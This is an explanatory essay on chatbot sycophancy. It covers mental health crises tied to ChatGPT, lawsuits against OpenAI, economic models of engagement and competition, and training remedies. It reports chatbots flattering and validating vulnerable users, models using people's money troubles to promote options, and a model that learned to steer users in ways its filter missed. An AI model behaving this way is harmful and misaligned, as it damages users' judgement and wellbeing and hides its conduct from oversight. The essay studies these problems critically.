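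The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The true number of such crises is probably far higher, since reporters could count only the cases they found. Some of these people might also have fallen ill anyway, because with so many users, some crises will coincide with chatbot use by chance. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

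OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures count everyone whose messages showed these signs, whatever the cause, though people often quote them as the number of users ChatGPT harmed. They would include someone who was already psychotic and asked ChatGPT about a delusion, even if it answered well.

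Small percentages are also sensitive to errors in detection. Suppose that 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. It would report about 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would not be ill. The method can also miss people, because someone with a serious delusion may use ChatGPT only for recipes, or may express the delusion in terms that sound reasonable.

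Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who studies have suggested make up 5% to 15% of the population. That range estimates how many people might be susceptible, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed possible signs of illness. The share of users whom a chatbot has made ill could be much smaller than either figure.

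OpenAI also took its sample after it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, so the estimates are weak evidence of how common these signs were in the spring of 2025. If OpenAI could apply the same method to stored conversations from that period, a higher rate would be some evidence that GPT-4o had contributed. The company would still have to allow for changes in who was using ChatGPT and how openly they discussed their problems.

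### Where the cases stood in December 2026

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding in San Francisco. In February 2026 a court agreed to coordinate the first twelve, which came from several California counties and raised common questions of law and fact. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Brooks and Shamblin suits among them. By December the proceeding included 33 suits, one of them the Habib family's. Judge Ethan Schulman can manage the cases together before trial, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury.

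| Proceeding | Who is suing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431), San Francisco | Users and bereaved families, in 33 suits | Before one judge, with no reported verdict or trial date |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | A plaintiff claiming wrongful death | Continuing separately from the state cases |
| Florida's suit, state court | The state's attorney general | Pending since June 2026 |
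| Eight separate suits, state courts | The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Pending since 14 October 2026 |

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause *Lyons* while the state cases went ahead. According to Daily Journal (2026), the judge refused in April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceeding would resolve everything in the federal one. Like the Florida ruling in Garcia's case, this decision let the suit continue but did not settle whether a chatbot had caused a death.

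The private plaintiffs rely mainly on product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defect can be in the design or a failure to warn. Negligence requires proof that the company did not take reasonable care. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes both types of claim, along with claims for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

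The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety. Florida's ten counts also include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida is also suing Altman personally, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The eight states that sued in October used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages.

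A consumer protection claim may be easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because a state can try to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's suicide. The states also have other complaints, including bad medical advice and the collection of children's data, so they could win without a court finding that sycophancy was harmful.

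In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company added that no system could be perfect and that states should pursue policies for the whole industry. Protections for teenagers would not have covered Brooks, Soelberg or Shamblin, who were all adults.

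### Did OpenAI use sycophancy to build dependency?

The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm users and prolong conversations because longer use brings in training data and paid subscriptions. The complaint alleges, for example, that Brooks upgraded to the paid version immediately after ChatGPT told him he would need it to develop his theory further. The eight states similarly argue that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion are evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

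Part of this claim has good support. The history of HH shows that approval and engagement influenced a sycophantic release, and that the company had some warning from its own staff.

This does not show that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, and the company called the flattery unintended. The Florida complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, but researchers had measured it in several companies' models years earlier, and some of it appears before any training on approval. The suggestion that Brooks should upgrade may have been a sales tactic or may have reflected the limits of the free version.

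Florida also overstates some of the research. It cites the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues to show that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent. That was one of the trial's results, but participants chose how long to talk, so it does not show that the chatbot was the cause.

The states can win without proving that OpenAI planned to create dependency. A company can be negligent if it ignores a foreseeable risk, even if it never intended harm. The objections to HH within OpenAI are better evidence that the risk was foreseeable than that the company had such a plan.

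Company documents could settle more of this than public statements have. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the June 2026 subpoena, which New York's attorney general served on behalf of 42 states, covers both sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. The most useful records would be the weights on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, the full A/B test results and any discussion of vulnerable users before the release. OpenAI has said it is cooperating with the investigation.

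### The companies' defences

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as "a software-based service". If the San Francisco court accepts this, the families could lose their strict liability claims, although negligence claims might survive. The ruling in Garcia's case favours the families but does not bind a California state court. Decisions about social media are mixed. One California court dismissed a claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court asked whether particular features of a platform were products. The families therefore have reason to focus on features such as memory and excessive agreement rather than ChatGPT as a whole.

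AI companies can also argue that their chatbots' output is protected speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for material other people post. That law fits chatbots less well than social networks because chatbots compose their own replies.

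A more technical defence relies on the requirement, in many design-defect cases, that the plaintiff identify a safer design the company could have used. National Law Review notes that this may be difficult with a language model, because nobody can trace a particular sentence to a line of code. The difficulty is real but probably not decisive, because a developer can change a reward and measure whether the model flatters people less without explaining every word it produces. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, which suggests that a safer design was feasible.

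Causation will be the hardest issue for many plaintiffs. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that it will probably decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that those claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT is partly an argument about causation. The company can make a similar argument about anyone who was already ill or who ignored advice to get help.

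Under California law, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing an injury, not that a product was the only cause. A jury could accept that a person was already ill and still find that months of validation from a chatbot made a crisis worse. Such a verdict would apply to one person's history and would not show how often chatbots cause harm. A family could also lose because it could not prove what would have happened with a different model, even if approval training had made the replies more dangerous.

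## Why subscriptions and competition leave the harm unpriced

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm, but only after someone has suffered it and only if they can prove the cause. A price could work earlier. If flattering people cost a company money straight away, it would have a reason to stop before anyone got hurt. The argument that the market for chatbots fails to do this has three premises and a conclusion:

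- Users judge a reply as soon as they read it.
- Some of the harm comes later, to them or to other people.
- Buyers can't see that harm when they pay.
- A company whose chatbot flatters people can therefore gain users without bearing the cost.

The premise about quick judgement holds well for clicks, which people make within seconds, but less well for subscription payments. A subscriber decides every month whether to keep paying, and someone who has felt worse since signing up can cancel. A flat subscription even gives the company a reason to discourage endless chatting, because each message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. The company needs subscribers to renew, so the argument depends on whether people who are worse off notice in time and connect it with the chatbot.

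### Costs to oneself and costs to others

An internality is a harm that people do to their future selves and fail to take into account when they choose, as when someone talks to a companion app until three in the morning and then struggles through work. An externality is a harm to people who are not party to the transaction. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel. A friend who never gets an apology bears part of that harm but can't cancel the user's subscription.

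The two problems need different remedies. A tool that locks the app at midnight could help the tired user, who would like to sleep more. It wouldn't help the friend, because the person who took the advice is happy with it. Better information might not help the friend either, since some people would choose flattery even if they knew it would hurt someone else.

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a critique of companion platforms, uses "externality" loosely to include harm that users themselves suffer. It points out that companies market emotional connection while disclaiming responsibility for emotional outcomes, and that people often blame a user's distress on poor judgement or self-control. Economists would call much of this harm an internality, but the company doesn't bear it in either case.

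### A model of people who stay longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of online platforms whose users have impulses that conflict with their considered preferences. The paper introduces the model with the example of a guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host may reasonably refill it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

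In the model, a person works through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the person's impulsive side, in which case they move on to the next one automatically. Otherwise their considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. The considered side also decides whether to open the app at all, and it does so only if the expected benefit is positive. For people who do open it,

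expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the person wanted. The second covers the part in which only impulse kept them there. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, raising p has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
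|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that watched only usage would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises use always leaves the user with no benefit. Content that holds the considered side's interest for longer also lengthens sessions, by raising q, but this benefits the user. A company can't tell from session length alone which of the two is happening. In many products moreishness and quality probably rise together, so the user's benefit rises at first and then falls while use keeps growing.

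The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes their behaviour shows what they prefer. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to fix an engagement metric.

The model fits compulsive chatting fairly well. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who had said they were leaving stayed on without enjoying it, much like the second part of a session in the model. The model may also explain why, in Chai's test, the reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. If people didn't want some of the extra conversation, they would have had less reason, on reflection, to come back.

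Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits bad advice poorly. In the model, the user's reflective side knows what the content is worth and correctly predicts the user's own overuse. But a user who mistakes flattery for impartial advice would choose the flattering adviser again even on reflection. The model also leaves out how past use can change what a person needs later, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge is part of addiction. A dependent user may keep returning well past the point at which they would quit in the model.

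### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the gap between what people do and what they would choose in advance. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Researchers paid a randomly chosen group of app users $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. Using the apps less now evidently makes it easier to use them less later, which means the apps are habit-forming.

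Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they expected to stick to their own plans.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. According to their later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

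The 31% estimate comes from volunteers using social media and browsers early in the pandemic, and applying it to chatbots would be a mistake. Much chatbot use consists of practical questions that people don't want to ask less often. Someone who leaves a social network may also lose touch with friends who stay, which is mostly not a risk with chatbots. A person who gives up a companion app does lose the companion, which may be easier or harder to bear than losing touch with friends.

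The method applies to companion apps better than the specific estimate does. A researcher could offer users of a companion app a lock on their own use, then measure how many set it and what they would pay to keep it. This would help distinguish a product people enjoy from one they can't stop using. Results varied among social media users, which suggests analyzing the heaviest users separately.

They estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. People can overuse a product and still be better off for having it, and the same could be true of most people who use ChatGPT.

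### Whether buyers can see what they are getting

The participants in that study underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so they had a good idea of their own weakness. Users of a sycophantic chatbot seem to know much less. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the flattering adviser objective. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, even as their own attitudes grew more extreme. A buyer can compare two subscriptions on price and speed, but doesn't see the advice that a franker chatbot would have given.

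*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who described sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, and reports that some had stopped using AI for emotional matters. Their departure gives the company a signal, but an unclear one, because the remaining customers haven't noticed the flattery or don't mind it, and their ratings will look better than before.

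So the premise that buyers can't see the harm is too strong, but it is true of many of them, probably most often those who rely on a chatbot to judge their own conduct.

### What competition rewards

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could have a reason to flatter users even if nobody rewarded agreement. Most accounts of sycophancy instead say that companies supply it because users like it. In the paper's economic model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is in one subject, such as mathematics. A user then asks about another, such as law, without knowing how good the chatbot is at it. The company is competing for users who want the best assistant, so it wants the answer to make the chatbot seem as reliable at law as it is advertised to be at mathematics.

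An honest chatbot moves from what the user already believes towards what the evidence suggests, and it moves further when its evidence is better:

honest answer = user's belief + β × (evidence − user's belief)

Here β is the chatbot's precision, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user's estimate is 0 and the evidence points to 10. A chatbot with a precision of 0.9 would answer 9, while one with 0.5 would answer 5. An answer further from the user's estimate therefore suggests higher precision, so a weaker chatbot should exaggerate to seem stronger, perhaps by answering 7 instead of 5. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration remains the best policy when users check every answer with the same probability.

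The result can change when users mostly check answers that surprise them. A check hurts the weaker chatbot on average, because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so it gains by staying close to what the user expects. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the chatbot's best policy includes some sycophantic answers, such as answering 4 when the honest answer is 5. The range of sycophantic answers widens as the advertised reliability approaches perfection. Sycophancy disappears if the chatbot is almost as good at the user's topic as advertised, or if it knows almost nothing about the topic.

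This is a theory about incentives, not evidence that any company trains its models this way. If it is right, a company that stopped using thumbs-up ratings would still have a commercial reason to train models that agree with people. Boasting about a model's best results would strengthen that reason.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence that competition is not steadily increasing sycophancy. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy.

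They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Beforehand, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that last difference was only marginally significant.

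The ordinary chatbot also did not push people to extremes, though it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. It brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot seems to have provided enough useful information to outweigh its slant. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this benefit almost disappeared.

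These findings can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues'. In Cheng and colleagues' research, people preferred an adviser who took the user's side to one who disapproved. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people slightly preferred an ordinary amount of flattery to a large one. Users may like a moderate amount of flattery, much as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found a half-strength relationship-seeking model the most attractive. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were also less personal than a quarrel with a partner, and no one had weeks to grow attached to the chatbot.

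A market that has settled on a moderate amount of sycophancy is better than one where sycophancy keeps increasing. But users choose the amount that suits them at the time, and their choice doesn't reflect the harm to other people, such as a friend waiting for an apology. More competitors would not necessarily help. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), a theoretical study of generative AI in general, shows that adding a platform or a model to a market can leave users worse off.

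### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. Some users, however, found it cold.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether, then restored it for paying users within days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that this happened within 24 hours. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users can now choose its personality.

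The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This is the clearest evidence that competition can penalise a safer chatbot. Experts considered the product an improvement for vulnerable people, but OpenAI treated its weaker appeal as an emergency. That doesn't mean OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic to meet the goal. A company can also attract daily users with faster answers or better search, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", though a count of daily users doesn't measure whether the engagement is healthy.

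It is also uncertain what the people who complained had lost. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, and scored the replies out of ten. Empathy was almost identical, at 8.7 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis, 9.2 against 8.4, but was slightly more inclined to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

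An automated system from the researchers' own company did the scoring, and nearly all the empathy scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. Users may also have missed GPT-4o's agreement or manner, which an empathy score doesn't capture. Still, most people never have a crisis in front of a chatbot, so they would have no chance to notice the improvement, though they would notice a change of tone in the first reply.

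### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. People posted thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some users tried to build their own copies of the model. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o.

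*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts that protesters wrote under the hashtag #keep4o. It found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, in about 13%. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 such posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Many users complained that the replacement was inadequate for them, and some objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. One complaint was that, from September 2025, the company could move a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user had picked.

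People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, and their posts can't show whether GPT-4o was good for them. A chatbot could both help and hurt the same person. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

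The episode is most useful to the economic argument as evidence about switching. Customers normally discipline a company by going elsewhere. Wu points out that a rival model is not a real alternative if people can't carry over their established way of using the old one. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, makes the related point that attachment gives the company's decisions economic force, because the company controls the memory and the model on which the relationship depends. An attached customer who dislikes a price rise or a new policy has more to lose by leaving.

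OpenAI shut GPT-4o down despite the protests, which counts against the idea that companies always give in to their most attached users. Few users were that attached, and the company had moved some of the warmth they wanted into its newer models. The lawsuits may also have played a part. Small notes that several wrongful death suits name GPT-4o specifically, though OpenAI cited only usage and its newer models in its announcement.

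### Advertising

OpenAI added ads to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans a few days before it retired GPT-4o, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on how chatbot companies can combine advertising with subscriptions, cites an OpenAI post from August called "Testing ads in ChatGPT".

An extra message costs money for a company that relies on flat subscriptions, but it gives a company that sells advertisements another chance to show one. Advertising makes a free user who chats for an hour more valuable than one who gets an answer and leaves, which strengthens the incentive to lengthen conversations. Conversation length is the metric that Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives the most reason to distrust. Advertisers also become a second set of customers, whose interests may conflict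 with the user's. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, many models used a person's money troubles to promote an option when a business told them to.

Introducing advertisements does not show that OpenAI has changed how it trains ChatGPT. A company that damaged users' trust could also lose more in subscriptions than it gained in advertising. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models this trade-off by simulating a platform whose free users may leave or subscribe depending on how it has treated them.

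Subscriptions alone do not solve the problem, as companion apps show. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* notes that Character.AI, for example, charges for memory, faster replies and newer models. When customers pay for a relationship, whether they renew depends on their attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that discourage users from leaving, warns that these platforms are well placed to exploit the needs people bring to them.

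### When the market does punish flattery

Public complaints ended the April 2025 update within days, faster than any court or regulator could have acted. This reputational pressure worked because the flattery was absurd and easy to share in a screenshot. The previous version was also sycophantic, but it stayed in use. The market is therefore a reasonable check on flattery that embarrasses a company but a weak one on flattery that users mistake for good advice.

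Businesses that buy chatbots have more reason to object to sycophancy. A firm whose coding assistant praises faulty code will find out when the program fails, and it can compare suppliers by counting errors. If such customers bring in enough revenue, a developer may make its models franker for everyone. This argument from incentives is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of business customers leaving a supplier over sycophancy. Their tests would also miss the fault that matters to a lonely user, because a model that is strict about code can still tell someone they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

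Another objection is that adults may know what they are buying. OpenAI defends its plans for an adult version of ChatGPT with "the principle of treating adults like adults". If a person understands that a companion will always take their side, has thought about how that might harm them, and still wants it, there is by definition no internality. Calling every affectionate chatbot a market failure would ignore the comfort many people get from one.

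It is hard to tell this person apart from one who would like to stop. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more use in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. Both raise usage. The way to find out is to ask people before they start a conversation and see whether they would pay for a limit. Even then, a user's informed consent covers only the harm to that user.

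### How law can put a cost on the harm

Liability makes a company pay for some of the injuries its product causes, and social media companies have begun to face it. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million. It was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands more pending. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that liability could push platforms to take account of the harm their designs do to users. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those in that case.

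Whether liability changes a company's behaviour depends on how often victims win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering feature earns an extra $100 million a year from 100 million users and seriously injures 100 of them. If all 100 recovered $6 million each, the feature would cost the company $600 million, and the company would drop it. If only ten could prove that the chatbot caused their injury, it would cost $60 million, and the company would keep it. The difficulty of proving causation, which is the main obstacle in the suits against OpenAI, therefore also determines how strongly liability discourages harm.

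Liability can also cover harm to third parties, as when a family sues because a user killed their relative. But it works only for injuries large enough to be worth a lawsuit. Nobody will sue over an apology they never received or a month of bad sleep, though across hundreds of millions of users, such losses could add up to more harm than the rare catastrophes.

Rules can apply before anyone is hurt. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law cover companion chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into these products. The economic question is whether such measures change the training signal. A warning label or a crisis protocol may save lives, but a company can comply with either and still reward its model for replies that keep people talking.

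New York's SAFE for Kids Act goes further by restricting the system that optimises for engagement. It bars social media platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. An equivalent rule for chatbots might forbid developers from training on session length or return visits in products for minors.

Such a rule would miss any sycophancy that a model learned before approval feedback was introduced, and Yang and colleagues found that most of it had appeared by then in the open models they studied. It would also let companies use engagement to choose between finished models, unless it covered A/B tests too. A regulator would also have to know what a company rewards, which developers rarely disclose. Liability for the outcome avoids some of these problems, because the company can look for the cheapest fix itself, wherever in its process the sycophancy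 arose.

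## What developers can change in training and testing

Developers can act against sycophancy when collecting feedback, training a model, testing it before release, and after release. OpenAI's own measurements show large improvements since GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was also safer in independent tests. However, most of these tests grade a model's replies, and a reply alone doesn't show whether the person who read it was better off months later.

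### Asking users later

A developer could ask users about a conversation after they have seen its results. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot makers should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users who opted in could report days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal. Larger studies could use validated questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing.

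A general questionnaire about life satisfaction is an imprecise way to judge a chatbot, because a person's health, job and marriage affect their satisfaction far more than most conversations do. Anderson and colleagues therefore want developers to combine such questionnaires with questions about the particular decision the user discussed. For the user whose sister forgot their birthday, a developer might ask whether the two are speaking again.

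Few users would answer a question about regret. Users seldom leave even a heart, which takes a single tap, and most of the Character.AI users in the year-long survey skipped the second questionnaire. A low response rate is less of a problem when developers compare whole models. Suppose users rate their regret from 1 to 7, their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a new model lowers average regret by 0.1. A developer would need about 3,500 answers about each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 20 responds, the developer would have to give each model to 70,000 people, which is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. However, the test would take weeks longer than one based on clicks, and a bigger sample would not help if people in crisis were the least likely to answer.

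Measuring regret also misses some harms. The Anthropic study of rated conversations suggests that people don't regret a false belief while they still hold it. A model could lower reported regret by persuading people to feel content with a bad decision. Delayed feedback is better informed than a click, but a model can still learn to exploit it.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google warn against using return visits to measure users' long-term interests. They point to recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. Developers of these systems realised that clicks often conflicted with users' longer-term interests and began to optimise for "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could fail in the same way if the company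 measures satisfaction by return visits.

### Crediting a reply for what happens later

Delayed answers are harder to use in training because training has to make particular replies more or less likely. Someone who sends 20 messages a day receives 560 replies in four weeks, and one regret score at the end doesn't show which of them helped. Friends, work and sleep will also have affected the outcome. Denton and colleagues note that researchers who follow people over time face the same difficulty, and that these researchers' findings usually arrive too late to influence how developers train a model.

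Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them that the other person is probably just busy does no harm once. Over several weeks, such answers can put off an honest look at the relationship, yet a rater who sees one answer at a time would never penalise them. The researchers suggest three kinds of training signal, in rising order of cost:

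- **Habits within a reply.** A grader checks whether each reply does things that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. This is cheap, but researchers would first have to confirm that these habits lead to better outcomes for chatbot users.
- **Predicted outcomes.** A second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and the developer rewards replies that improve the prediction.
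- **Whole conversations.** The developer compares complete conversations and favours those that ended in less regret. Nobody has to divide the credit between replies, but the developer has to wait for every outcome.

Suppose the second model predicts a 60% chance of a good outcome. A comforting reply lowers that to 55%, and a later reply that asks what the user would do if the answer were no raises it to 65%. The first reply loses five points and the second gains ten, so training can use both without waiting for the real outcome. Anderson and colleagues recommend a mathematical form called potential-based shaping, in which these extra rewards add up, over a whole conversation, to a total that the replies can't change. These rewards speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall. The developer must still include the real outcome in the reward and decide what counts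 as a good outcome.

Anderson and colleagues propose these methods but do not test them, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would give better advice.

### Changing the rewards

Developers can act sooner by changing the rewards they already use. The simplest change is to put less weight on user approval. In the invented example with two rewards, that was enough to make sycophancy fall instead of rise. Developers can also subtract reward for agreement, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

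According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then made those scores part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In an early A/B test, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

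The A/B result is the more convincing of the two because it came from a random sample of replies to real users, but both results depend on how OpenAI recognised sycophancy. If it used the same grader for training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to be sycophantic in ways that grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical essay on the model's release, accepts that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that making it subtler was a large improvement, but argues that punishing visible flattery will eventually teach models to flatter unnoticed, which is more dangerous. The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues gives this worry some support, since filtering out false confirmations led the model to steer users in a way the filter mostly missed.

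OpenAI also continued to learn from user approval. GPT-5 was a group of models with a router that decided which one should answer, and the company continuously trained the router on signals that included users' preferences and when they switched models. The router did not write replies, so this is a weaker use of approval than the thumbs reward in HH.

### Rules and examples of kind disagreement

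A written rule does little until a developer turns it into examples for training and standards for testing. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH. In autumn 2025, OpenAI turned its rules into such examples and standards. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company made the Model Spec more explicit about supporting users' relationships with other people and not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies.

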